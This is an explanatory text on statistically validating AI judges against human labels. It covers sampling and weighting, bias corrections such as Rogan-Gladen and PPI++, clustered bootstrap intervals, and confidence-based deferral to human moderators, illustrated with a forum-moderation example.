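Some AI judges agree with people almost equally often on every kind of case that researchers have checked. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), GPT-5.4 mini and eight trained annotators applied the same criteria to an AI assistant's replies to doctors and patients. They agreed on 95.4% of 3,864 verdicts. The researchers also split the results by language (English or Chinese) and by what each criterion assessed (facts, clinical interpretation, use of context or safety). Agreement was lowest for use of context in Chinese, at 91.1%.

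Such even results are more useful than a high average because, if agreement within each group stays the same, overall agreement can't fall below 91% for any mix of those languages and criteria. That minimum isn't guaranteed for other chatbots, as the researchers acknowledge, because a single model, GLM-5, wrote all the replies. High raw agreement could also partly reflect criteria that most replies meet.

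A developer can also avoid much of the problem by testing the judge on cases from actual use. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* compared a judge with physicians on real patients' exchanges with an AI system about surgery. The judge agreed with the physicians' reference verdicts 93.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.85. Because the tested cases resembled the target cases, this is weaker evidence that judges transfer to different kinds of cases, but the resemblance is an advantage for a clinic with similar patients and the same AI system.

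## Choosing which cases to label, and correcting the score for the choice

To make the tested sample resemble the target cases, a developer can list those cases, pick some by a rule that gives each case a known chance of selection, and have people label the ones picked. The chances don't have to be equal, because the developer can use them to correct the score for any type of case that the sample over-represents.

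### Simple random samples

A simple random sample gives every target case the same chance of being selected. Suppose the forum received 100,000 posts last month and has moderators label 1,000 of them, chosen at random. Apart from chance variation, the sample has the same base rate and the same mix of easy and hard posts as the whole month, so its scores need no correction. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance variation, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a share p measured on n cases. For raw agreement of 0.90 on 1,000 posts, it is about 0.01.

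This design requires many labels when the cases of interest are rare. If 1% of posts are harmful, a random sample needs about 5,000 posts to contain 50 harmful ones. If the judge catches 90% of those, the standard error of its sensitivity is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 50) = 0.04, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.82 to 0.98. The same sample contains 4,950 harmless posts, so the estimate of specificity is about ten times as precise. Halving the standard error for sensitivity would take 20,000 labels, nearly all of them on harmless posts.

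Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, presents software that reports no statistics for fewer than 15 cases and requires at least 15 human labels. These labels should be separate from those the developer used to tune the judge's prompt, since a judge will score better on the cases used to tune it.

### Stratified and enriched samples

In a stratified sample, the developer sorts all the target cases into types, called strata, then draws at random within each type. The sorting must use information available before anyone labels the cases, such as the board, the length of the post or the AI judge's verdict. An enriched sample takes more than a proportional share from the types where rare cases are concentrated.

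Take the judge with sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 and a base rate of 1%. Of 100,000 posts, it flags 10,800, of which 900 are harmful, and clears 89,200, of which 100 are harmful. The forum can afford 1,000 labels and could spend them in three ways:

| Sample | Flagged and cleared posts | Harmful posts expected | Standard error of raw agreement | Standard error of the share of flags that are right | Standard error of sensitivity |
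|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | About 108 and 892 | 10 | 0.0095 | 0.027 | 0.09 |
| Stratified, in proportion | Exactly 108 and 892 | 10 | 0.0030 | 0.027 | 0.09 |
| Enriched with flagged posts | 500 and 500 | 42 | 0.0019 | 0.012 | 0.12 |

Stratifying by verdict fixes the number of flagged posts in the sample, which cuts the error in raw agreement by two thirds. The judge is wrong on 92% of the posts it flags and 0.1% of the posts it clears, so a random sample that happens to contain a few extra flagged posts gets a noticeably lower score.

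Enriching a sample with posts the judge flagged turns up four times as many harmful posts as random sampling, but it measures sensitivity slightly worse. Sensitivity depends on how many harmful posts the judge missed, and those are all among the posts it cleared, which get fewer labels in an enriched sample. A forum worried about missed threats therefore shouldn't enrich its sample this way.

### Weighting the sample back

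An enriched sample has the wrong case mix by design, so its labels need weights. Each labelled post stands for the number of target posts of its type divided by the number labelled. Suppose moderators find 42 harmful posts among the 500 flagged ones and one among the 500 cleared ones:

| | Posts last month | Labelled | Weight | Harmful posts found | Estimated harmful posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
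| Flagged | 10,800 | 500 | 21.6 | 42 | 907 |
| Cleared | 89,200 | 500 | 178.4 | 1 | 178 |

The judge and the moderators agree on 42 + 499 = 541 of the 1,000 labelled posts, or 0.54. Weighting gives the right answer for the month:

0.108 × (42/500) + 0.892 × (499/500) = 0.90

The weighted counts also fill in the two-by-two table, from which the forum can calculate kappa (0.14) and specificity (0.90). Estimated sensitivity is 907 / (907 + 178) = 0.84, but the 178 comes from a single missed post. If the moderators had found no missed posts, the estimate would have been 1.00, and with two it would have been 0.72. A 95% interval that allows for this runs from about 0.48 to nearly 1.

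Large weights also magnify human mistakes. If moderators wrongly call one harmless post in 500 harmful, that adds about 178 nonexistent misses to the month's total and makes a good judge look much worse.

A better way to find missed posts is to stratify by a second signal that doesn't come from the judge. Suppose users reported 2,000 of the cleared posts, and these include 80 of the 100 harmful posts the judge missed. Labelling 500 of the reported posts should turn up about 20 harmful ones, each representing only four posts. Some of the other 87,200 cleared posts still need labels, because they include about 20 harmful posts, but most of the estimate no longer depends on finding one or two harmful posts by chance.

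Weighting fails in two situations. It can't correct for a type of case that has no labels, so the forum's old sample can't be used to estimate agreement on screenshots. It also fails if agreement changes within a type, because even correct weights are then applied to the wrong agreement rates. The forum predicted that overall agreement would be 0.55 after it opened its satire board, assuming that the judge would still agree with moderators on 40% of ironic posts. If the board's irony is subtler and the judge agrees with moderators on only 20% of ironic posts, overall agreement will be 0.41.

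*BiAxisBias* (2026), a study of bias in language models, states that neither of its two human-coded samples can be used to estimate how common each label is among all 8,000 responses. Two annotators coded 80 responses chosen to be difficult, and then a broader mix of 300. They agreed on 49% of their labels for the model's rationale in the first sample and 73% in the second.

### How much stratifying saves

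Search engine researchers increasingly ask language models to judge which documents are relevant to which queries. Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling*, tested how many of those judgments people have to check. Their procedure draws one judgment at a time, compares it with a human label, recalculates the agreement score and stops once the margin of error falls to 0.05.

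They first looked for a good way to sort the judgments into strata. The best single feature was the label the model had assigned, which predicted the model's mistakes better than its confidence did. This held for all three models and all three document collections.

The savings depended heavily on which agreement score was being estimated. For the average distance between AI and human grades, stratifying by label and confidence cut the number of human labels for one model from 824 to 115, which is the source of the paper's headline saving of up to 85%. For kappa, the largest saving was about 20%, and on one collection stratifying needed at least a third more labels than random sampling. The estimates of kappa for Qwen3 30B on that collection also averaged 0.13 to 0.15 when the true value was 0.21, an error larger than the intended margin.

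Merlo and colleagues blame the lopsided strata in that collection, where the models called over 85% of the documents irrelevant. The strata in the forum example are also lopsided. Stratifying by verdict greatly helps a score that averages over all cases, but does much less for one that depends on a few rare cases in a very large stratum.

### Picking informative cases

Developers can also use AI verdicts to choose which individual cases people label. *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges* (Unell, Dullerud and colleagues, 2025) compares seven ways to choose cases, including random choice, stratifying, and picking cases on which several models disagree. It scores each method by how well it estimates the intraclass correlation between human and AI ratings. The abstract reports up to 41% better precision than random choice. The poster names cluster-based selection as the best method, with a gain of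 up to 31% when labels are scarce.

The same group later proposed a different method. Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, start from the fact that agreement between two AI models costs almost nothing to measure on every case. On the forum, the method would work like this:

1. Have the judge and four other models rate all the posts, and calculate the judge's average agreement with the other four.
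2. Draw 20 random samples of, say, 25 posts, and calculate the same agreement within each.
3. Keep the sample whose figure is closest to the figure for all posts.
4. Have moderators label only that sample, and use it to estimate the judge's agreement with people.

Across five judges and 15 sets of human ratings, the average error was 18.7% lower than with random samples, and the method needed about a third fewer labels for the same accuracy. In a case where experts cost $500 an hour, that saved 25 labels and about $1,040. But the method gave a more accurate estimate than a random sample in only 53.8% of single trials, so a developer, who runs the comparison once, has only a slightly better than even chance of benefiting from it.

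The method also assumes that a sample on which AI models agree with one another to a typical degree is typical for agreement with people. That is doubtful for some tasks, since Cong and colleagues found that difficulty for people and difficulty for models were only weakly related in news summaries. Because the method selects for a particular result, the usual formulas for a margin of error don't apply. A random or stratified sample is safer when a developer has to show others how uncertain the score is.

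### Correcting the share of cases an AI judge flags

Often the developer cares less about agreement than about the true rate of something, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that are correct. An AI judge's count is usually off. If b is the true rate, the judge's positive rate is b·q1 + (1 − b)(1 − q0), where q1 is sensitivity and q0 is specificity. Solving for b gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

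true rate = (AI positive rate + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to AI judges, using a set of human-labelled cases to estimate q0 and q1. Suppose q0 = 0.7 and q1 = 0.9, and 20% of answers are correct. The judge approves 0.20 × 0.9 + 0.80 × 0.3 = 0.42 of them, more than twice the true rate. The correction recovers the truth:

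(0.42 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.12 / 0.6 = 0.20

Another approach, the difference estimator, subtracts the human rate from the judge's rate on the labelled cases, then subtracts that gap from the judge's rate on the target cases. It is the core of prediction-powered inference, a family of methods that combine many AI verdicts with a few human labels. If the labelled cases are a random sample of the target cases, the expected gap is 0.42 − 0.20 = 0.22, and the estimate is again 0.20.

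The two methods come apart when the labelled cases have a different base rate. Suppose the developer reuses an older labelled set in which half the answers were correct. The judge approves 60% of those, so the gap is only 0.10. Lee and colleagues compare five estimators, and with these numbers they give:

| Method | What has to be the same in both sets | Estimate (true rate 0.20) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the judge's rate as it is | Nothing, but the judge's errors must cancel out | 0.42 |
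| Take the human rate in the labelled set | The true rate | 0.50 |
| Difference estimator | The average gap between AI and human verdicts | 0.32 |
| Share of approvals and rejections that were really correct answers | What an AI verdict says about the truth | 0.39 |
| Rogan-Gladen | Sensitivity and specificity | 0.20 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the Rogan-Gladen estimate stays unbiased under distribution shift. This is true when only the base rate changes, and they acknowledge that it fails if a feature such as length or style affects the judge differently in the two sets.

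Difficulty is the most likely reason for the judge's sensitivity and specificity to differ between the labelled set and the target posts. The earlier example judge matches moderators on 97% of easy posts and 65% of hard ones. On a labelled set split evenly between the two, its sensitivity and specificity are both 0.81. If 80% of the target posts are hard, both are 0.71 on those posts. With a true rate of 0.20, the judge flags 37% of the target posts, and the Rogan-Gladen correction gives an estimate of 0.29. If the labelled set also had a true rate of 0.20, the difference estimator would give 0.26, which is closer. Rogan-Gladen does worse here because it divides by q0 + q1 − 1, which magnifies any error in the two rates.

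Lee and colleagues suggest correcting the score separately within strata, such as short and long answers. This helps if the developer can tell which stratum a new case belongs to. Posts are harder to sort by difficulty than by length, so a change in difficulty usually requires new labels.

The Rogan-Gladen correction also depends on how the labelled set was collected. It still works if the set has extra human-positive cases, but not if it has extra AI-positive cases, because labelling mostly posts the AI flagged distorts both sensitivity and specificity. A developer who chose cases by AI verdict must weight the set before estimating either.

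### The price of the correction

The correction removes a bias but adds noise, because sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. With AI verdicts on an unlimited number of target cases, and human labels on n1 positive and n0 negative cases, the standard error is approximately:

√[(1 − b)²·q0(1 − q0)/n0 + b²·q1(1 − q1)/n1] / (q0 + q1 − 1)

In the example with a true rate of 0.20, 100 labels of each kind give a standard error of 0.062. If people had labelled 200 random target cases and ignored the judge, the standard error would have been √(0.2 × 0.8 / 200) = 0.028. Using the AI verdicts, however many there are, more than doubles the standard error.

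Lee and colleagues reduce the noise by labelling a small pilot set first, then collecting more of whichever kind of case contributes more uncertainty. Here their rule gives about 141 negatives and 59 positives, which lowers the standard error to 0.053, still far above 0.028. On a forum with few harmful posts, finding that many positives also requires checking many posts.

They also worked out when the corrected AI estimate has a lower variance than human labels alone, assuming many labels. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85, even in the best case, where half of all cases are positive. With a judge that scores 0.9 on both, the corrected estimate has the lower variance only if the true rate is between 17% and 83%. For a forum where 1% of posts are harmful, counting harmful posts by hand in a random sample would be better.

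None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena votes beat human-only labelling in this respect, although Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. On AlpacaEval, another set of human preferences between chatbot answers, the much cheaper GPT-4.1-mini beat it. So the outcome depends on the task as well as the judge.

The noise can even make a ranking worse. The researchers ranked six chatbots by win rate, using 10% of the human votes to estimate the judge's error rates, and repeated this with 100 random splits:

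| AI judge | Exact ranking recovered, uncorrected | Exact ranking recovered, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1, with 40% of votes for calibration | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's raw verdicts already ranked the chatbots well, and a correction based on few labels mostly added noise. With more labels, the correction helped.

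### Labelling a random part of what the AI judge has rated

If the human labels come from a random sample of the target cases, the developer can do better than Rogan-Gladen. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples the difference estimator always has a lower variance, unless the judge is perfect. A refined version called PPI++ is better still. It starts from the human rate and adds only part of the information from the judge:

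estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (AI rate on the target cases − AI rate in the sample)

If the judge is useless, the best λ is 0 and the method uses only the human labels. If the judge is good, λ is close to 1 and the formula is nearly the difference estimator.

The researchers tried this on about 1,400 Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other chatbots, with human labels for a tenth of each set. The 90% intervals for a win rate were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan-Gladen, which is nearly the whole range from 0 to 1. By the standard formula, the 41 to 49 human labels behind each interval would alone give a width of about 0.25. The two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, thus seem to have added little or nothing, and the main benefit of PPI++ was that it widened the intervals much less than Rogan-Gladen did.

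Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, shows how to plan such a study in advance. In a two-stage design, the AI judge rates all N cases, and people then rate some of them, each with a chance π that the researcher sets. The estimate is the average AI rating plus a correction from every case that people rated:

estimate = (1/N) × [sum of all AI ratings + sum over labelled cases of (human rating − AI rating)/π]

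If people rate one case in ten, each correction counts ten times, because it represents that case and nine others that nobody checked. A bad AI judge makes the estimate noisier, but the estimate is still valid because the researcher knows exactly the probability, π, that a case is chosen for human rating.

How many labels the judge saves depends on R², the share of the variation in human ratings that the AI ratings predict. To match the precision of n* human ratings, a study needs at least n* × (1 − R²) of them, however many cases the AI rates. With R² = 0.7 and AI ratings of 2,000 cases, 65 human ratings are as good as 200. For yes/no verdicts, R² is the square of phi, so the formula also shows what the forum's judges are worth:

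| AI judge | R² | Fewest human labels that can match 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Original forum judge (phi 0.41) | 0.17 | 167 |
| Sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, base rate 50% | 0.64 | 72 |
| Sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, base rate 1% | 0.07 | 187 |

The same judge saves almost two thirds of the labels on a balanced set but only 7% when harmful posts are rare, because most of its flags are then false. Arawjo's simulations suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a judge is worth using to save labels if R² is at least 0.4, and not worth using if R² is below 0.2.

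The chance π can also differ between types of case, so that people rate more of the cases the judge predicts badly. In one of Kim's examples, the judge rates 500 cases of each of two types, with an R² of 0.8 for the first type and 0.3 for the second. The design that matches 200 human ratings with the fewest human labels uses 33 for the first type and 61 for the second. The total of 94 is only slightly less than the 101 needed if people rate the same share of both types. Kim finds savings of up to 13% when the two types differ a great deal and barely 2% when they differ moderately.

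R² has to come from a pilot, which is the weak point. A pilot that is small or has unusually easy cases may overstate R², and the study will then have too few labels. Kim advises planning with a deliberately low R².

### Why high agreement doesn't make the correction unnecessary

Many researchers check that an AI judge agrees well with people, and then run statistical tests on its raw verdicts as if people had given them. Arawjo found that this produces too many false discoveries. For many agreement measures on numerical ratings, the risk of a false discovery was greatest when agreement was "almost perfect". A researcher using one real judge with "substantial" agreement would have published a difference that didn't exist.

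A small bias is enough to cause this. Suppose two chatbots each break a rule in 10% of their replies, and the judge catches 90% of violations by either. It wrongly flags 5% of the first chatbot's harmless replies and 8% of the second's, perhaps because the second writes more bluntly. The judge agrees with people on 94% of the first chatbot's replies and 92% of the second's. But it flags 13.5% of the first chatbot's replies and 16.2% of the second's, and with 5,000 replies from each, that gap is almost four standard errors. Collecting more AI verdicts would make the false result look more certain.

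To correct it, the researcher needs human labels for both chatbots. Pooling the labels to make a single correction would repeat the mistake that caused the problem, which was assuming that the judge makes the same errors on both.

### Cases that share a prompt

The standard errors so far assume that the labelled cases are independent. But if a developer collects ten replies to each of 100 prompts, the judge may misread a prompt and get most of the replies to it wrong. Survey statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent cases by dividing the total by 1 + (k − 1)r, where k is the number of cases per prompt and r is the correlation between errors on the same prompt. With r = 0.3, the 1,000 replies count as about 1,000 / 3.7 = 270 independent ones.

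A developer can allow for this by resampling whole prompts, a form of the bootstrap. The developer draws 100 prompts at random from the original 100, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each drawn prompt keeps all ten of its replies. The developer then calculates the score, repeats the draw and calculation thousands of times, and takes the range of the middle 95% of the scores.

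*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) uses this approach to compare two models on 118 tasks. Each of 20,000 resamples keeps both models' scores on a task together, so a hard task counts against both. GPT-6 beat GPT-5.5 by 14.2 points at recovering hidden laws, with an interval of 8.9 to 19.7. Its lead at predicting new data was 1.2 points, with an interval of −1.5 to 4.0, so it is unclear which model is better at this. According to the paper, these intervals account for chance in the choice of tasks, but not for how much a model's results vary from run to run.

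The bootstrap needs a fair number of prompts. Arawjo warns against using it on fewer than 100 cases, so it would be unreliable for a study like the psychosis one, which had 64 replies to only 16 prompts.

Adding cases also can't make up for having too few raters. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, divides the variation in a score by source, including the cases and the raters, and points out that adding cases doesn't help if disagreement among raters is the main problem. If one unusually strict moderator labels all 10,000 posts, the score will be a precise estimate of the judge's agreement with that moderator but may be a poor estimate of its agreement with moderators in general.

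### What to report about the sample

Readers can judge whether a score applies to their own cases if a validation report includes:

- **The target cases.** Where they come from, over what period, and which types the sample doesn't cover.
- **The selection rule.** Whether the sample is random, stratified or enriched, with the number of target cases and labelled cases of each type, so that readers can calculate the weights.
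- **Exclusions.** How many ties, abstentions and contested cases were dropped, and the score with them included.
- **The full table of verdicts,** for each important type of case as well as overall, with the base rate in the sample and an estimate of the base rate in use.
- **The uncertainty.** An interval for each score, the number of positive cases and separate prompts behind it, and the method used to calculate it.
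- **The people.** How many labelled each case, how often they agreed on these same cases, and whether they saw the AI's verdict first. In *DyMT-ESB* (2026), annotators looked again at only the cases where they had disagreed with the AI judge, this time with its label and reasoning in view. The paper rightly warns readers not to treat the result as an independent measure of agreement.
- **Tuning and correction.** Whether any labelled cases helped to shape the judge's prompt, and what a corrected score assumes.

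For the forum's enriched sample, a short paragraph can report most of this: "Two moderators, who did not see the AI's verdicts, labelled 500 flagged and 500 cleared posts, drawn at random from last month's 100,000 posts. We excluded none and used none to tune the judge. With the sample weighted to match the whole month, raw agreement is 0.90, specificity is 0.90 and about 1% of posts are harmful. Sensitivity is 0.84, but this depends on one missed post and could be as low as 0.48."

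## Does high agreement justify delegating to the model?

Once the forum has a sound estimate of how well its AI judge agrees with moderators, it has to decide whether the judge may act on posts that no moderator will read. The usual argument for letting it is short: the judge agreed with people on the cases they checked, so it will do well enough on the rest. That step relies on four premises:

- The new cases resemble the tested ones.
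- The average error rate is what matters, whichever errors the judge makes and wherever they fall.
- The human verdict is the right standard.
- If the judge goes wrong later, someone will notice in time.

An agreement score can be excellent while any of these is false.

### What a perfect record rules out

Suppose moderators label 300 random posts and the AI judge agrees with them on every one. If the judge disagrees with moderators on a share p of all posts, the chance of 300 agreements is (1 − p)^300. For p = 1%, that is 4.9%. The perfect record therefore rules out only disagreement rates above about 1%, at 95% confidence. In general, if there are no disagreements in n random cases, the upper limit on the disagreement rate is roughly 3/n. On a forum with 100,000 posts a month, a 1% rate would mean 1,000 posts on which the judge and moderators disagree.

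The record is even weaker evidence about harmful posts. If 1% of posts are harmful, the sample contains about three. A judge that caught all three could still have a sensitivity as low as 0.37, because a judge with that sensitivity would catch all three about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). Even a judge that marks every post harmless has a 4.9% chance of a perfect record, because 4.9% of random samples of 300 posts contain no harmful ones.

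Any other kind of post that makes up 1% of the forum has the same chance of being absent from the sample. If the sampling excluded a kind of post, as it did the screenshots, the bound doesn't cover that kind at any sample size. It also doesn't cover posts from next year, when users may have learned which wordings get past the judge.

### The cost of each mistake

Take 10,000 posts, 1% of them harmful, and the judge with sensitivity and specificity of 0.9. As before, it misses 10 harmful posts and wrongly flags 990 harmless ones. Suppose a false alarm costs the forum 1 unit, and review by a moderator who never makes mistakes costs 2 units per post. The total then depends on the cost of a missed post:

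| | A miss costs 1,000 | A miss costs 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge decides everything | 990 + 10,000 = 10,990 | 990 + 50,000 = 50,990 |
| Moderators decide everything | 20,000 | 20,000 |

If each miss costs 1,000, delegating saves the forum almost half the cost of having people read every post. At 5,000 per miss, delegating costs two and a half times as much as human review. The break-even point is about 1,900 per miss. The judge has a raw agreement of 0.90 and a kappa of 0.14 in both columns, so neither score is enough to decide whether to delegate.

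Of the 8,920 posts the judge clears, 10 are harmful, or 0.11%. If a miss costs the forum 1,000 units, leaving a cleared post unread costs 1.1 units on average, which is less than the 2 units for a review. If a miss costs 5,000 units, the average cost rises to 5.6 units, and the review is worthwhile.

An average can also hide where the errors fall. A judge that is wrong on 1% of posts might make scattered mistakes that affect everyone a little, or it might misjudge every post in a dialect that makes up 1% of posts. A team of moderators is less likely to fail in the second way because different people read different posts, whereas a single model tends to repeat its mistake.

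### Whether the human verdict is the right standard

An agreement score counts every disagreement as the judge's error, but sometimes the label is wrong. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) checked this in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, using 240 answers that a supplied text was supposed to support. Two AI judges both contradicted the benchmark's label on 26 of these. A team member who couldn't see the labels or the AI verdicts reviewed the 26 and found that the text failed to support the label on 24. With corrected labels, the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 rose from about 87% to 98%. The correction rests largely on one person's readings, but a gap of that size could easily lead a developer to reject a good judge.

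Moderators disagree about whether a mild insult is harmful, and there is no definitive answer. The cost example, however, assumed perfect reviewers. If a single moderator misses more than about 6% of the harmful posts that a careful panel would catch, letting the AI judge decide everything is cheaper even when a miss costs 5,000. A forum that compares its AI judge with a perfect moderator will therefore delegate too little.

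### Letting the judge decide only some cases

The forum can also combine the judge and the moderators through deferral, in which the judge decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a person. Suppose 8 of the judge's 10 misses are among the 1,000 cleared posts about which it is least confident. Moderators can review those posts for 2,000 units and catch the 8. At 5,000 units for each of the two remaining misses, the total is 990 + 2,000 + 10,000 = 12,990, which is cheaper than using either the judge or the moderators alone. But if the judge's confidence were unrelated to its errors, the same review would catch only about one miss, and the total would be about 47,400.

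Deferral therefore needs a measure of confidence that tracks errors and a defensible threshold. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed a method that provides both for comparisons between two answers:

1. Prompt the model several times, typically five, each time with a few example verdicts from a different human annotator. Average the probabilities it gives to each answer. If these simulated annotators lean in different directions, confidence is low.
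2. Have people label a few hundred cases drawn from the same source as the new ones.
3. Choose a target, such as disagreement with people on at most 10% of the cases the model decides, and an acceptable risk of missing the target, such as 10%.
4. Start with a very strict confidence threshold. Among the labelled cases above it, calculate an upper confidence limit for the disagreement rate. Lower the threshold step by step, and keep the last one before the limit exceeds the target.
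5. Let the model decide new cases above the threshold and leave the others undecided.

Simulating annotators helps because models are often overconfident. On one set of chatbot answers, GPT-4 Turbo's probabilities differed from its actual agreement with people by an average of 0.22. Simulating annotators reduced that gap to 0.10.

An invented example with 500 labelled posts shows how the fourth step works:

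| Confidence threshold | Labelled posts above it | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper limit (90% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 60 | 1 | 1.7% | 6.3% |
| 0.95 | 100 | 5 | 5.0% | 9.1% |
| 0.90 | 200 | 14 | 7.0% | 9.9% |
| 0.80 | 300 | 27 | 9.0% | 11.5% |

For a target of 10%, the method picks 0.90, so the judge decides about 40% of posts. At 0.80 the observed rate is also below 10%, but that could be luck. Jung and colleagues tested the less cautious rule of relying on the observed rate. With GPT-4 as the judge, this rule met the target in only 48% of runs on one dataset and 54% on another.

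The full method tries cheaper models first. Mistral 7B decides the cases it is confident about, GPT-3.5 gets the remainder, and GPT-4 gets whatever is still undecided, each with its own threshold. Jung and colleagues repeated every experiment with 1,000 random splits between labelled and new cases:

| Cases | Target agreement | Share the models decided | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
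| Summaries (TL;DR) | 90% | 56% | 91% |
| Chatbot Arena | 85% | 63% | 91% |
| Chatbot Arena | 80% | 78% | 91% |
| Auto-J | 80% | 43% | 90% |

Without deferral, GPT-4 agreed with people on about 78% of the Chatbot Arena cases and 63% of the Auto-J cases. The method raises agreement by leaving some cases out. At the 90% agreement target for summaries, a developer with a million comparisons would still need people to judge about 440,000 of them.

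Leaving out hard cases also made the consensus filter misleading, but the developer can apply this rule to new cases because it requires only the model's confidence. The cases left out tend to be harder for people. On Chatbot Arena, about 90% of human annotators sided with the majority on cases the models decided, compared with 82% on cases they declined. A fair human baseline is therefore higher for the decided cases than for all cases.

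### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee applies to average agreement on the cases the models decide, so, like raw agreement, it can hold even when a model misses every case of a rare category. Suppose 1% of posts are harmful and a model labels every post "harmless" with full confidence. It would almost always pass a test for 97% agreement using 500 labelled posts, and it would then decide every post.

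A forum worried about threats should set a target for the share of harmful posts among those the judge clears. If a review costs 2 units and a miss costs 5,000, leaving a cleared post unread makes sense only if its chance of being harmful is below 2/5,000, or 0.04%. To show this at 95% confidence, moderators would have to label about 7,500 cleared posts above the threshold and find no harmful ones. That is far more than the 500 labels in the experiments and would cost 15,000 units. The expense makes sense for a judge that will handle millions of posts, but not for a single batch of 10,000.

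### How well confidence works in current judges

The models in *Trust or Escalate* are old, but Li and colleagues tested the same idea in 2026 with JEV, a cheap commercial model that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and no text. Cases below a threshold of 0.9, fixed in advance, went to GPT-6 instead of a person. JEV decided 68.5% of the 1,610 comparisons, and the other 31.5% contained 85% of its errors. Together the two models scored 93.4%, slightly above the 92.5% GPT-6 scored alone.

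The right threshold varied widely between kinds of case. JEV could decide every case on RewardBench and stay within half a point of GPT-6, but to do the same on JudgeBench it needed a threshold of 0.99 and had to defer on 90% of the pairs. A developer who set the threshold on ordinary chatbot answers and then used it for logic puzzles would accept many wrong verdicts.

Li and colleagues recommend setting the threshold separately for each use, with about 100 labelled cases and a cautious rule like the one in *Trust or Escalate*. In their simulations, replacing the observed loss of accuracy with a pessimistic estimate cut the risk of losing more than two points from about 45% to about 5%. They then tried the procedure live on 570 comparisons from two new sources, where JEV alone was 14 points less accurate than GPT-6. Using both models matched GPT-6's accuracy of 90.2%, but only by sending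 74% of the cases to GPT-6.

On some cases, a model's confidence doesn't help identify its errors. When JEV had to spot false statements in general prose without a source to check against, it agreed with human labels 53.5% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.91. The much more expensive GPT-5.4 did little better, at 56% with a confidence of 0.96. No confidence threshold would have helped, because JEV was no more confident when it was right than when it was wrong. JEV was also overconfident when the worse of two answers was more elaborately written. At a confidence of 0.9 or higher, it was wrong on 7.9% of such pairs, compared with 1.5% when the better answer was more elaborate.

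A second model can't catch mistakes that it would make too. JEV and GPT-6 were both right or both wrong on all but two of the 2,332 items for which JEV reported full confidence. JEV was right on 97.8% of these items, so about 50 errors would have remained even if GPT-6 had checked every item. Some of those are probably mistakes in the labels, but only a human reviewer could find out which.

### When new cases are not drawn like the old ones

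The guarantee in *Trust or Escalate* assumes that the new cases and the labelled ones are drawn at random from the same pool. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation of this assumption by setting the thresholds on answers from some chatbots and applying them to answers from others. The method still met its targets in more than 90% of runs, though the models decided somewhat fewer cases (55% at the 85% target, down from 63%).

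Larger changes did more damage. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, had two small language models choose from fixed lists of options, for example to sort news stories by topic or answer exam questions. They set thresholds meant to keep errors at or below 10% of the answered cases, with 90% confidence. Then they changed the cases in nine ways, such as new subjects, different base rates and requests that fitted none of the options. With three training runs per model, this gave 27 tests for each way of measuring confidence:

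| Measure of confidence | Smaller model: tests over 10% error | Smaller model: cases answered | Larger model: tests over 10% error | Larger model: cases answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 15 of 27 | 43% | 5 of 27 | 56% |
| Learned from several signs of uncertainty | 5 of 27 | 38% | 3 of 27 | 56% |
| Full SHIFT-JEV system | 4 of 27 | 33% | 6 of 27 | 60% |

If the new cases had resembled the labelled ones, we would expect roughly three failures or fewer in each set of 27. The usual confidence measure, highest probability, produced five times that many on the smaller model. A better measure helped a lot, but every rule that let the model answer a useful share of cases still led to some failures.

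On two of the new subjects, banking requests and financial news, 30% to 60% of the smaller model's answers were wrong even among the 5% it was most confident about. In another test, the researchers deleted the correct option, so every remaining option was wrong. With either model, the full system still answered about 60% of those questions.

The system had no failures at a stricter target of 5% error, but only because it answered almost nothing, so Saeed and colleagues rightly call that result vacuous.

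The models had at most 4 billion parameters, and the tasks had answer keys instead of human verdicts. Stronger models would probably make fewer errors on the same changes, but the guarantee would be no more valid for them because it depends on how the cases were drawn, not on the quality of the model.

### The argument that no learner can match people everywhere

There is also a theoretical argument that a model trained on human behaviour must fail somewhere. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, by van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, presents a proof that learning to behave like a person from examples is computationally intractable, meaning the time required grows too fast for any computer.

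The proof imagines a learner that receives situations together with human responses to them. It has to produce a program, no longer than a set limit, that does slightly better than chance:

P(the program's response is humanlike) ≥ share of possible responses that are humanlike + a small margin

According to the proof, a fast learner of this kind could also solve a problem already known to be intractable. The problem is to determine, from inputs with yes/no labels, whether some short program predicts the labels perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. Schröder and colleagues conclude that language models must fail to respond as people do on some inputs.

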